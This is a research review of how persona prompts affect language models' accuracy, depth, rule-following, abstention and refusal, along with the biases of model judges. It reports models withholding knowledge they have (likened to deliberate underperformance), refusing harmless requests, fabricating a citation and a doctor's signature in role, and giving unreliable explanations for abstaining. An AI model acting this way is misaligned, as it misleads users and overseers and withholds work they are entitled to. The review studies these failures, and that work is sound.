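The grading program accepts only the letters A to D and counts "idk" as an error, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model tried the questions and got them wrong. With the prewritten reasoning, the kindergartener's A-level scores fell to between 2 and 6 percent, well below the 25 percent or so expected from random guessing. The models had mostly stopped answering, so these scores don't show how accurate they are when they do answer. A model that obeyed the random-guess prompt would also score about 25 percent on questions above its level, but all three scored at least 66 percent.

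One of Qwen's answers shows how a model can adopt a persona's voice without losing its own ability. Playing a kindergartener, it had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. In its reasoning, it noted that a child that age could not understand the problem, considered answering "I don't know", and settled on a compromise: "Let's try to make the tone childish but the math precise." It then substituted −2 for x, got zero, and presented x + 2 in a cheerful tone as the solution to a puzzle. This is a single example, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the example fits the scores.

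The three models may not all have been playing the child. Sarapat and colleagues had another language model rate how well each response matched the role's voice on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages with the role-only prompt were between 1.2 and 1.5. Those averages include the college student and the teacher, whose voices are close to the model's default. OLMo's ratings varied so much between roles that some must have been very low, and the researchers observed that it rarely mentioned its role while reasoning. OLMo may have ignored the persona, which is a different failure from Qwen's.

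Larger models are no better at imitating a persona with little knowledge. Two Gemma models with 26 and 31 billion parameters also scored about the same in every role. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared several models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on 750 reading comprehension questions. The pupils got 68.7 percent right. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, got 97.4 and 98.5 percent, although the prompt added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

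### Asking for mistakes

A persona prompt can also include explicit instructions to make errors. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, had seven models play a middle school student who is bad at math. In early trials, describing the student in a single sentence did not change the output, so they wrote a much longer prompt. It lists four difficulties, such as careless arithmetic and second-guessing, and instructs the model to make realistic mistakes and label each mistake. A matching prompt describes a strong student. Each model answered 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K three times.

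The last column of the table is GPT-4o's rating of how different the two students' reasoning looked, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast). The other columns are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 | 2.9 |
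| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 2.7 |

According to the paper's introduction, most of the drops were smaller than 5 percent, but in these results four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 points. With the strong-student persona, the models scored about the same as with no persona, as in most of the expert-persona experiments.

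OpenAI's o1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, lost no points. It still hesitated and made errors when playing the weak student, and its contrast rating was as high as Llama-3.1-70B's. Senthil Kumar and colleagues noticed that models often made a mistake, as instructed, and then corrected it before the end. o1 did this most. They suggest that this comes from training to check and revise work.

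The researchers also asked each model to review its answer and make it fit the student better. Claude's accuracy fell from 74 to 27 percent after this step, while o1's stayed at 99 percent. Adding a racial background to the description of the weak student instead raised Claude's accuracy to between 88 and 90 percent for all three backgrounds tested, possibly because the extra description drew attention away from the instruction to make mistakes.

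Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, repeated the weak-student test on other models and found the same wide variation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 percent, close to the earlier result, and Olmo-3.1-32B only 19, but Qwen-2.5-14B still scored 91. They then strengthened the persona without rewriting it. A model's next-token probabilities come from raw scores, one for each possible token. The researchers calculated these scores twice, once with the persona (z_persona) and once with the default "helpful assistant" prompt (z_default), and exaggerated the difference:

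new score = z_persona + α(z_persona − z_default)

With α at 0, the model behaves normally. Raising α to 1 cut Qwen's accuracy as a weak student from 91 to 31.5 percent, but its accuracy as a strong student fell only from 92.5 to 90. Even with α at 0, the weak-student persona was therefore pushing Qwen toward mistakes, but too weakly to change many of its final answers. With α at 2, accuracy fell to 11 percent for the weak student and 75.5 percent for the strong one, so the method was probably damaging the model's answers in general.

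### Older models that scored lower in role

In 2023, personas could lower scores substantially even when nobody asked the model to make mistakes. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 19 demographic personas to ChatGPT-3.5, none of which implied anything about skill, and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as law, physics and programming. Accuracy fell by more than a third when the model played a physically disabled person or a religious person, compared with a persona described only as "human". The "human" persona did about as well as no persona.

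Many of the errors were abstentions. As a religious person, for instance, the model declined a physics question, saying that its expertise lay in matters of faith. Abstentions made up 58 percent of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49 percent for the religious one, but less than 11 percent for the political, racial and gender personas. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas using only questions that the model had answered as both, and large gaps remained. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona scored 39 percent lower than the Obama supporter persona, in relative terms. This is one of the larger gaps, and it comes from a set of only 99 questions, but it shows that the persona could change the model's answers as well as its willingness to answer.

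When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. The prompts probably encouraged responses that fit the stereotype anyway. One said that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" but left the model to fill in what those abilities were. Telling the model not to refuse hardly helped, but changing the persona to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions did. An expert label can therefore raise a score by reversing a drop caused by another part of the persona.

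Other early experiments found a partial match with real people. In the study with Maxi's chocolate, which ran 1,296 dialogues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulated children generally gave more correct answers as their stated age rose from one to six. Salewski and colleagues found a similar developmental pattern in how simulated people of different ages explored when they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. But GPT-4 usually gave the right answer about where Maxi would look, even when simulating a one-year-old. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had already described such unrealistic accuracy as "hyper-accuracy distortion". In that study, simulated members of the public answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With the most advanced of six models, the majority got all ten exactly right.

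### Why the results differ

Personas could simply have less effect on newer models' accuracy. In the *Bias Runs Deep* experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's scores differed significantly from the "human" baseline with 5 of 12 personas, while those of the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 differed with all 12. But the trend isn't consistent. ChatGPT-3.5 lost a third of its accuracy when given the persona of a disabled person, but a January 2024 version of the same model lost less than two points as a weak math student. The more capable Claude 3.5 lost 25 points as a weak math student. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) found in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* that more capable models were generally better at staying within a simulated child's knowledge. Their prompts specified what the child knew and which misconceptions to keep, which may be why the result differs from the one for Norwegian fifth-graders.

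Reasoning before answering is another possible explanation, since o1 and the three RoleCapBench models all do it. The most direct evidence is from the same study by Xu and colleagues, which tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and with it set to high, in situations where an earlier model had shown too much knowledge. With reasoning, the model broke character slightly less often on isolated questions and slightly more often in longer conversations with a teacher. These differences are too small to explain a gap like the one between o1 and Claude, although checking its work may matter more in arithmetic, where the model can easily detect a planted error. GPT-4-turbo, which wasn't trained to reason before answering, also lost only 4.6 points.

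The wording of the prompt is the best-supported explanation, because RoleCapBench varied it while keeping the models and questions the same. Gemma correctly answered 84 percent of the questions above its role's level when the prompt only named the role, and 37 percent when the prompt told it to answer "idk". Similarly, in tests with weak math student personas, one sentence had no effect, but a detailed request for errors had large effects. Saying that errors are possible is apparently not enough, since models told that a fifth-grader "may not always answer correctly" still scored almost perfectly. A persona name doesn't specify whether the user wants the model to make a child's mistakes or only sound like a child, and models trained to be helpful will usually assume that a correct answer is welcome. But the wording doesn't explain everything, because OLMo and o1 hardly responded to explicit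 instructions.

### Losing an ability and declining to show it

A persona with little knowledge could make an ability unavailable, though only while the persona is in place, so that nothing the model does in that role draws on it. Or the model could still use the knowledge internally but leave it out of its answer. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but other evidence mostly suggests that the model is withholding what it knows.

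*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a misconception and respond to a teacher's correction. The models dropped the misconception and solved the problem from their own knowledge. They did so about as readily when the feedback concerned a different error, whereas a student who really held the misconception would need the relevant correction.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge that a persona denies having still affects its behavior. They gave models personas of consumers who had never heard of a certain product or organization. In 96 questions to each of two models, no persona claimed to know the item. The researchers also had personas rate obscure real items, such as psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". On a seven-point scale, real items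 with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, on average across five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. The invented names may just sound less credible, since the matching was imperfect and no real consumers took part for comparison. But we would expect this result if the models could deny their knowledge when asked about it but could not keep it from affecting their ratings.

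Measurements of a model's internal activity support the same conclusion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using this activity, then had the model play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompted personas changed what the model said but had little effect on the classifier's output. Even after the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character, false claims that the figure would have believed moved only 5 percent of the way from "false" to "true", though they scored higher relative to other false claims than before. The classifier may measure something close to truth, such as plausibility, and the tests concern beliefs, not skills like algebra.

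*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models used information their character couldn't have heard or understood in most of their replies. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived, so misunderstanding the character is probably not the main problem. The difficulty also doesn't come only from training models to be assistants. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models struggle to "unknow" things too, though they reproduce many typical human errors.

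Balog and Bakken came closer to matching real fifth-graders by limiting the information available to the model. Their system first extracts a limited number of facts from the passage, then has the model answer from those facts alone. If the answer isn't among them, the model can't look it up, however well it reads. An ordinary persona prompt leaves the whole passage available and relies on the model to act as if it had missed something.

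The errors that ChatGPT-3.5 made without abstaining are harder to classify. It may have been able to answer correctly but given worse answers to suit the persona, or the persona may have made its reasoning worse. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem arises when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In either case, lower scores under a weak persona are no reason to expect higher scores under an expert one, which could help only if the model had ability it wasn't already using.

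## Do expert personas improve open-ended work?

Someone who asks a model to answer "as a cardiologist" usually wants more than a correct fact. They may want the most dangerous possibility listed first, a plan another doctor could follow, and the vocabulary doctors use. Multiple-choice tests don't measure these qualities, because the model only picks from a list of answers. An expert persona could therefore make a treatment plan or a contract review more useful without changing exam scores.

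Researchers usually have another language model grade open-ended answers, and that model may itself prefer writing that sounds expert.

### Real requests with the role removed

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, searched two collections of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user gave the model a role and a substantial task. From each request they made two prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned the role. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, played the user and asked follow-up questions, so most conversations ran for three to five turns. Its questions depended on the earlier answers, so they could differ between the two conversations in a pair.

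For each request, a language model wrote checklists of three to seven yes-or-no questions, using the prompt without the role. One checklist covered expert depth, such as setting priorities and noticing exceptions. Another covered whether the plan, table or code was complete enough to use, and a third covered non-fabrication, meaning that the answer didn't add names, statistics or references without support. Qwen3.5-397B then applied the same checklists to both answers:

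score = 1 + 4 × (share of checklist items passed)

The "points" in the paper are changes in this score, expressed as a percentage of 5. A gain of 20 points is one full step on the scale, or 25 more items passed in every 100.

The researchers also added one to three mechanical rules to both prompts, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. A program checked each answer and passed it only if it followed every rule.

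| Model | Expert depth (change) | Completeness (change) | Non-fabrication (change) | Followed all rules, no role | Followed all rules, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
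| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

Depth rose by 18 to 20 points in all four Qwen models, whatever their size. GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and produced slightly less complete work. Llama's increase was not statistically significant (p = .11), although the paper counts it among the models that gained depth. The four non-Qwen models gained just under 5 points on average. The main analysis excludes tasks that the researchers classed as low in discrimination, presumably those on which answers hardly differ, so the effect on ordinary requests may be smaller.

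One example shows what the judge counted as depth. A user wanted Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described generic data-analysis steps. When asked to approach the task "as a data scientist", it chose a method for data in which few patients have sepsis. It also warned that the large volumes of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can cause dangerous brain swelling after a head injury. The response's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

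That score doesn't measure whether the advice was sound. The same answer recommended aggressive fluids for spinal injuries because another kind of shock "often mimics sepsis", but that resemblance is a better reason to find out which condition the patient has than to give aggressive fluids.

### One request, answered twice

Another example shows a gain and a loss in the same task. The user asked for a long, professional medical case study of a named woman with problems in her hips, pelvis and lower spine. The case study had to refer to images and photos and contain no commas.

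Without a role, the model refused to write the case study. It objected that the images did not exist and that the request involved details of personal hygiene, and offered to write a modified version. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, with measured angles for both hip sockets and a graded diagnosis of a slipped vertebra. In later turns it added a journal reference with volume and page numbers, and the signature of a department head at a named medical center.

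The role raised the depth and completeness scores from 1 to 5 and lowered the non-fabrication score from 5 to 2.6. A user who wanted a template would probably prefer the answer written with the role, but if it went into a patient's file, the file would contain a made-up source and a made-up doctor.

The refusal exaggerates both changes. A refusal contains no expert reasoning, so it fails every item on the depth checklist, and it contains no medical claims that could be fabricated. Fewer refusals under a role would raise average depth even if the answers themselves were no better. Ji and colleagues do not report how often the models refused in each condition, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

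### Broken rules

With a role, rule-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. This result doesn't depend on a model judge. The odds of following any given rule were about an eighth of the odds without a role (an odds ratio of 0.124). Answer length doesn't explain the drop, since adjusting for it changed the odds ratio only to 0.127.

The models' scores with a role were also surprisingly similar, ranging from 52 to 60 percent, compared with 75 to 89 percent without one. With a role, a model with 4 billion parameters came within six points of GPT-5.4. The scores may be similar because some rules become very hard for any model to follow once it has a role. Scores fell most on rules that apply to the wording throughout an answer, such as required or forbidden words, and less on rules about titles and section labels. But the wording of the prompts with roles could also have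 affected all eight models in the same way. Replacing the role with an irrelevant phrase would help distinguish these explanations.

Some independent evidence suggests a loss. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. The models generally followed checkable rules less accurately in character than without a persona, though the gap was smaller in larger models. These characters come with long descriptions and strong personalities, so a prompt like "you are an analyst" may not cause a loss of the same size.

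A broken rule doesn't always make an answer less useful. In one case, a user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and the added rule banned commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an explanation with four commas and failed, though the pattern itself had none. The program checked only for commas, so the first answer passed even though its pattern doesn't match "Monatsgehalt", the usual German word for a monthly salary.

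For someone feeding the output into other software, however, the extra explanation could break the whole process.

### Unsupported details

Ji and colleagues also conclude that personas increase unsupported real-world detail, but their main results support this only weakly. Non-fabrication fell by at most 2.45 points. Five models got significantly worse, two showed no clear change, and GPT-5.4 improved. Scores were high in both conditions, at 4.5 or more out of 5.

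The problem looks larger in head-to-head comparisons. When a judge compared answers with and without a role, the answer with the role won on avoiding fabrication only 22 to 36 percent of the time in the six models tested this way. But these comparisons can exaggerate small differences. Llama's answers with a role won 66 percent of the comparisons on depth, even though its checklist score for depth had barely changed.

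The size of the drop in non-fabrication scores also depends on the judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, the drop on the five-point scale was 0.02 with Qwen3.5-397B as judge, 0.16 with GPT-5.4 and 0.20 with Claude Opus 4.8. The main results rely on the Qwen judge, so they may understate the drop. None of the judges looked anything up, so a genuine reference that a model recalled from memory could lower its score just as an invented one would.

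Expert personas seem likely to slightly increase unsupported detail in some models, mostly because the answers are longer. The difference disappears among Qwen answers of similar length, but users still receive the longer answers and any unsupported details in them.

### How much of the gain is length?

The researchers used two methods to separate depth from length, both on the Qwen models, whose answers grew most. First, they kept only pairs in which the answer with the role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the other. Second, they used all the pairs and fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

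change in score = effect at equal length + b × (change in log length) + error

Before adjusting for answer length, the role raised depth by 0.97 on the five-point scale. After adjustment, the gain was 0.46 in the matched pairs and 0.36 in the regression, so between half and two-thirds of it was associated with longer answers. The gain in completeness shrank proportionally more, from 0.69 to 0.23 in the matched pairs and 0.21 in the regression. The remaining gains are still statistically significant.

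Neither method fully isolates the role's effect. Pairs of similar length come from tasks where the role didn't make the model write much more, and those tasks may be unusual. The regression adjusts for extra length that the role caused, so if some of that length is useful content, the regression partly removes its benefit.

A simpler test would compare the role with a plain request for detail, a condition Ji and colleagues did not include. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models answered 406 clinical scenarios with instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or neither, without any change of role. The detailed answers were more than three times as long as the concise ones, and scores rose with length. If "answer in detail" gives most of the same gain as "you are a cardiologist", the role is an indirect way of asking for a longer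 answer.

Length alone doesn't necessarily raise scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answers of about 230 characters from one model with answers of about 520 from another, and their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). For any given question, longer answers tended to score higher, but apparently because they covered more of the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers passed more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with passing items that required something to be absent. Checklists for depth mostly contain items of the first kind, so a role that makes a model write more has an advantage on them.

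### Depth at the cost of clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found a similar increase in depth with a different model and judge. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions written for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on each quality without being shown which prompt had produced them.

Of the four conditions, one gave the model no role and another used a general instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The other two used longer role prompts from a library. In one, the prompt was the one whose text was most similar to the question, and in the other, Gemini Flash chose from a shortlist of similar prompts.

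| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Most similar role | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by Gemini | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancel out. The general instruction produced about two-thirds as much gain in depth as the prompt that added the most, and about half as much loss of clarity. The longer prompts were written to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so the style the judge found less clear was partly the result of following them.

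On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain when climbing stairs, the role chosen by Gemini scored slightly higher overall than no role (4.40 against 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). The role scored higher than the plain prompt in medicine and psychology, but lower in the other four fields. These differences are small, and the overall score weights clarity and depth equally, which a particular user might not.

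Answers with the retrieved roles were also substantially longer, with more caveats, terminology and recommendations. The paper doesn't report or adjust for length, so it can't show how much of the extra depth would remain in a shorter answer.

### What a model judge rewards

The size of the gain in depth depends on the judge. In the sample of 200 pairs, all from Qwen3.5-397B, the gain was 0.28 to 0.37 when Qwen, Gemini or GPT judged the answers, but only 0.05 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. All four judges rated the answers with roles as more complete. For correctness, roles slightly raised the scores from Qwen and Gemini but lowered those from GPT and Claude. The sample seems unrepresentative, because scores from the same Qwen judge had shown a gain in depth of 0.96 for Qwen3.5-397B on the full set.

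This pattern is common among model judges. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 of them compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 86 percent of the individual comparisons, but on only 64 percent of those about factual accuracy. The judges also weighted the qualities differently, so one may prefer a detailed answer where another prefers a direct one.

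Some automated judges favor answers that merely sound expert. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added unnecessary jargon to answers, for instance changing "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". The scores from reward models, which are used to train chatbots, conflicted with the majority preference of human readers on more than half of the pairs of answers with and without the added jargon. Chat models used as judges differed most from human readers on length and vagueness.

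*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of false authority by adding invented citations and scholarly language to wrong answers and leaving the right ones plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79 percent of the time, and Gemma 4 26B only 51 percent, about the same as guessing. A warning about this bias raised the figures to 91 and 75 percent.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Added citations reversed only 3 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct judgments and 6 percent of o4-mini's, against 28 percent for the older GPT-3.5. This test counts only cases the judge got right before the change, whereas Yin and colleagues' figures also include mistakes the judge might have made anyway. It also leaves out cases where the added style changed the verdict of another strong judge, Gemini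 2.5 Pro, so it probably excludes some of the most misleading examples.

Layout can also affect which answer judges prefer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared plain prose with the same content formatted in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. A role that leads a model to write something like a consultant's report could therefore score higher even if the content stayed the same.

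Ji and colleagues checked their judge against people. Three annotators graded 100 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a prompt with a role, and their depth scores closely matched the judge's (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89). But the annotators used the same checklists as the judge, so the match shows only that the judge applied them much as a person would. A cardiologist might not find the answers deeper or more useful, and neither persona study reports a review by specialists in the relevant fields.

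Specialists have sometimes disagreed sharply with model judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced examiners graded rulings that models had written for a Polish legal qualification exam. Some rulings looked like authentic court documents but contained what the examiners called "cardinal errors", and the grades given by another model acting as judge differed substantially from the examiners' grades. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) found closer agreement between a model judge and a patent attorney, with an overall correlation of 0.72, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects.

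## Do personas change how readily a model takes a position?

Someone who tells a model to act as a blunt analyst often wants a verdict, such as whether to sign a contract, rather than a careful list of considerations. A persona could plausibly make a model more or less likely to give a verdict. Researchers have studied this effect far less than the effect on accuracy, and most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to measure something else.

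Declining to answer means different things for different questions. A model that declines to say whether 91 is a prime number either can't work it out or could have but didn't. Researchers can find out which by making the model answer and checking the result. A model that declines to say whether abortion should be legal may be following its developer's policy. That question has no answer key, so making the model choose shows only which side it picks when it has to.

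### How researchers measure willingness

Studies usually measure whether a model takes a position by labelling each reply. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), a judge model labels a reply "stance" if it argues for a particular view, "hedge" if it stays neutral or presents both sides, and "refusal" if it declines to answer or turns the question back on the user. In *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of unanswerable questions, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, however detailed it is. The judge in *MetaFaith* (2025) instead rates how assertive a reply sounds, from 0 to 1.

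Suppose someone asks whether the United States should stop using the penny. The table shows the grades four replies would probably get under each set of instructions.

| Reply | Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy | AbstentionBench | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, scrap it." | Stance | Not an abstention | High |
| "Probably scrap it, but I'm not certain." | Stance | Abstention | Middling |
| "It depends on what you value." | Hedge | Abstention | Low |
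| "I'd rather not take a side." | Refusal | Abstention | 1.0 |

The top score in the last row comes from a rule in the *MetaFaith* instructions that assigns 1.0 to any answer that "punts the question". The reason may be that a flat refusal contains no hedged claim. Under this rule, a persona that made a model refuse more often would appear to make it more decisive.

Studies also differ in which reply they count as better. *AbstentionBench* includes subjective questions and gives the model credit for not answering them definitively. *Beacon* (2025) instructs its judge to reward conviction and penalize replies that avoid a direct answer. A reply such as "It depends on what you value" could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

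The answer format also affects whether a model takes a position. In an example from *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the prompt gave GPT the claim that we are the last generation who can address climate change and the choices agree, disagree and neutral. GPT chose neutral and explained that the claim was compelling but debatable. Without the neutral option, the same mixed view would have appeared as a definite position.

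Verdicts on hedging are also fairly easy to overturn. *Jagged Judges* had nine leading models grade replies to political prompts, then challenged the grades over ten turns. When the challenger kept claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and 69 percent of those on refusal. These cases were deliberately borderline, and a judge in a persona experiment normally faces no challenge. Repeating or trivially altering the prompt changed only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, averaged over all the tasks in the study. Still, if borderline verdicts change this easily under challenge, a persona's tone might change some of them even when the substance of the reply stays the same.

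### Choosing "unknown" when an answer exists

With factual questions, researchers can test whether a model that declined to answer could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, without personas. In the current version of the paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each solved 1,000 logic problems by deciding whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. The models then received the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option, which was always wrong because every problem had a definite answer.

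The models chose the "Unknown" option 34.5 percent of the time, and their average accuracy fell from 79.4 to 59.5 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 23.2 percent on the harder of the two problem sets. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which a model had chosen it, the models got about 66 percent of them right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

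So the models had declined some problems that they could solve. A rough calculation suggests how many. Suppose a model can work out a share k of these problems and guesses on the rest. Then:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

This gives k = 0.32, so the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined and were guessing on the other two-thirds. They mostly declined the problems they were less likely to get right. With "Unknown" available, they attempted 65.5 percent of the problems and got about 91 percent of those right, compared with 66 percent of the problems they had declined. Both unwillingness and inability led the models to decline problems, but inability seems to have been the larger cause.

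Ling and colleagues attribute abstention more to the prompt. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. They conclude that the extra option triggers the behavior, and that models may have learned to imitate abstention without being uncertain. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it seems to have been unsure and to have chosen the only option left for expressing that.

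Removing the "Unknown" option also implies that the premises prove the conclusion either true or false, so a model that can't prove it true has some reason to answer "false". Part of the 66 percent may come from this inference rather than from anything the model had worked out when it chose "Unknown".

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that they sometimes abstained after reaching a solution. A separate classifier labeled the reasoning as having reached the correct conclusion in 41 percent of the abstentions and the wrong one in 37 percent. The classifier is imperfect, though the researchers checked 300 cases by hand. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered 94.6 to 100 percent of the time that the problem had no determinable answer. A model's own explanation is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it was unable or unwilling to answer.

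The effect of a persona on a model's score depends heavily on the type of question. When ordinary four-option exam questions had "Unknown" as an extra option, the models chose it at most 7.4 percent of the time. A persona that made a model more or less ready to take a position would hardly affect the score on such a test. On the logic problems, the same persona could change the score by many points without changing what the model can work out.

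When the models answered the problems they had declined, they got almost two right for every one wrong. Under Wei and colleagues' scoring rule, a model more willing to answer would therefore score higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about twice the credit for a right one.

Text in a system prompt can change how often a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention on unanswerable questions with a carefully written system prompt, and the "idk" instructions in RoleCapBench had a similar effect on two of its three models. Both specify when the model should decline. A persona such as "you are a cautious scientist" leaves the model to infer this, and results from the child personas in RoleCapBench suggest that it often won't.

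### Refusals of harmless requests

Demographic personas can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured these false refusals in 16 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The first has a definite answer, but people can reasonably disagree about the other two.

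The researchers used 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and nine wordings of the prompt. Three wordings left the answer format open, three added "Only answer with the label", and three also told the model that it had to pick one of the options. The researchers combined each text with ten random pairings of persona and wording, for a total of 127,010 prompts per model.

The persona prompts asked how someone else would judge a text, for example whether "a Black person" would classify it as offensive. None of them told the model to adopt a persona. The persona-free version told the model to classify the text. The comparison therefore changes the question as well as adding a persona, because with the persona prompts the model has to predict what members of a group think.

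On average, the models refused 1.4 percent of the sentence tasks, 5.6 percent of the politeness tasks and 14.7 percent of the offensiveness tasks. The table shows the percentage of offensiveness tasks that each of five models refused. The first and last columns are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | No persona | Persona, all wordings | Persona, open format | Persona, restricted format |
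|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 75.0 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 94 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.4 | 23.5 | 54.6 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 13.2 | 39.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B refused about half the time or a little less when the prompt named a persona and left the answer format open. They almost never refused when the prompt had no persona or told them to reply with only a label. A researcher who used only label-only prompts would have concluded that personas have no effect on these two models.

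Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues say that models tend to refuse more when the format is open, but the two Llama 2 models are exceptions. Llama2-13B refused three-quarters of the prompts even without a persona, and restricting the format made it refuse more.

The researchers measured how much the refusal rate depends on each factor. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They also fitted a regression to the log-odds of refusal, where each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The choice of model shifts the log-odds by up to 9.3, not counting the two Qwen2.5 models, which almost never refused. The task shifts them by up to 4.2, the persona by 2.7 and the wording by 2.0.

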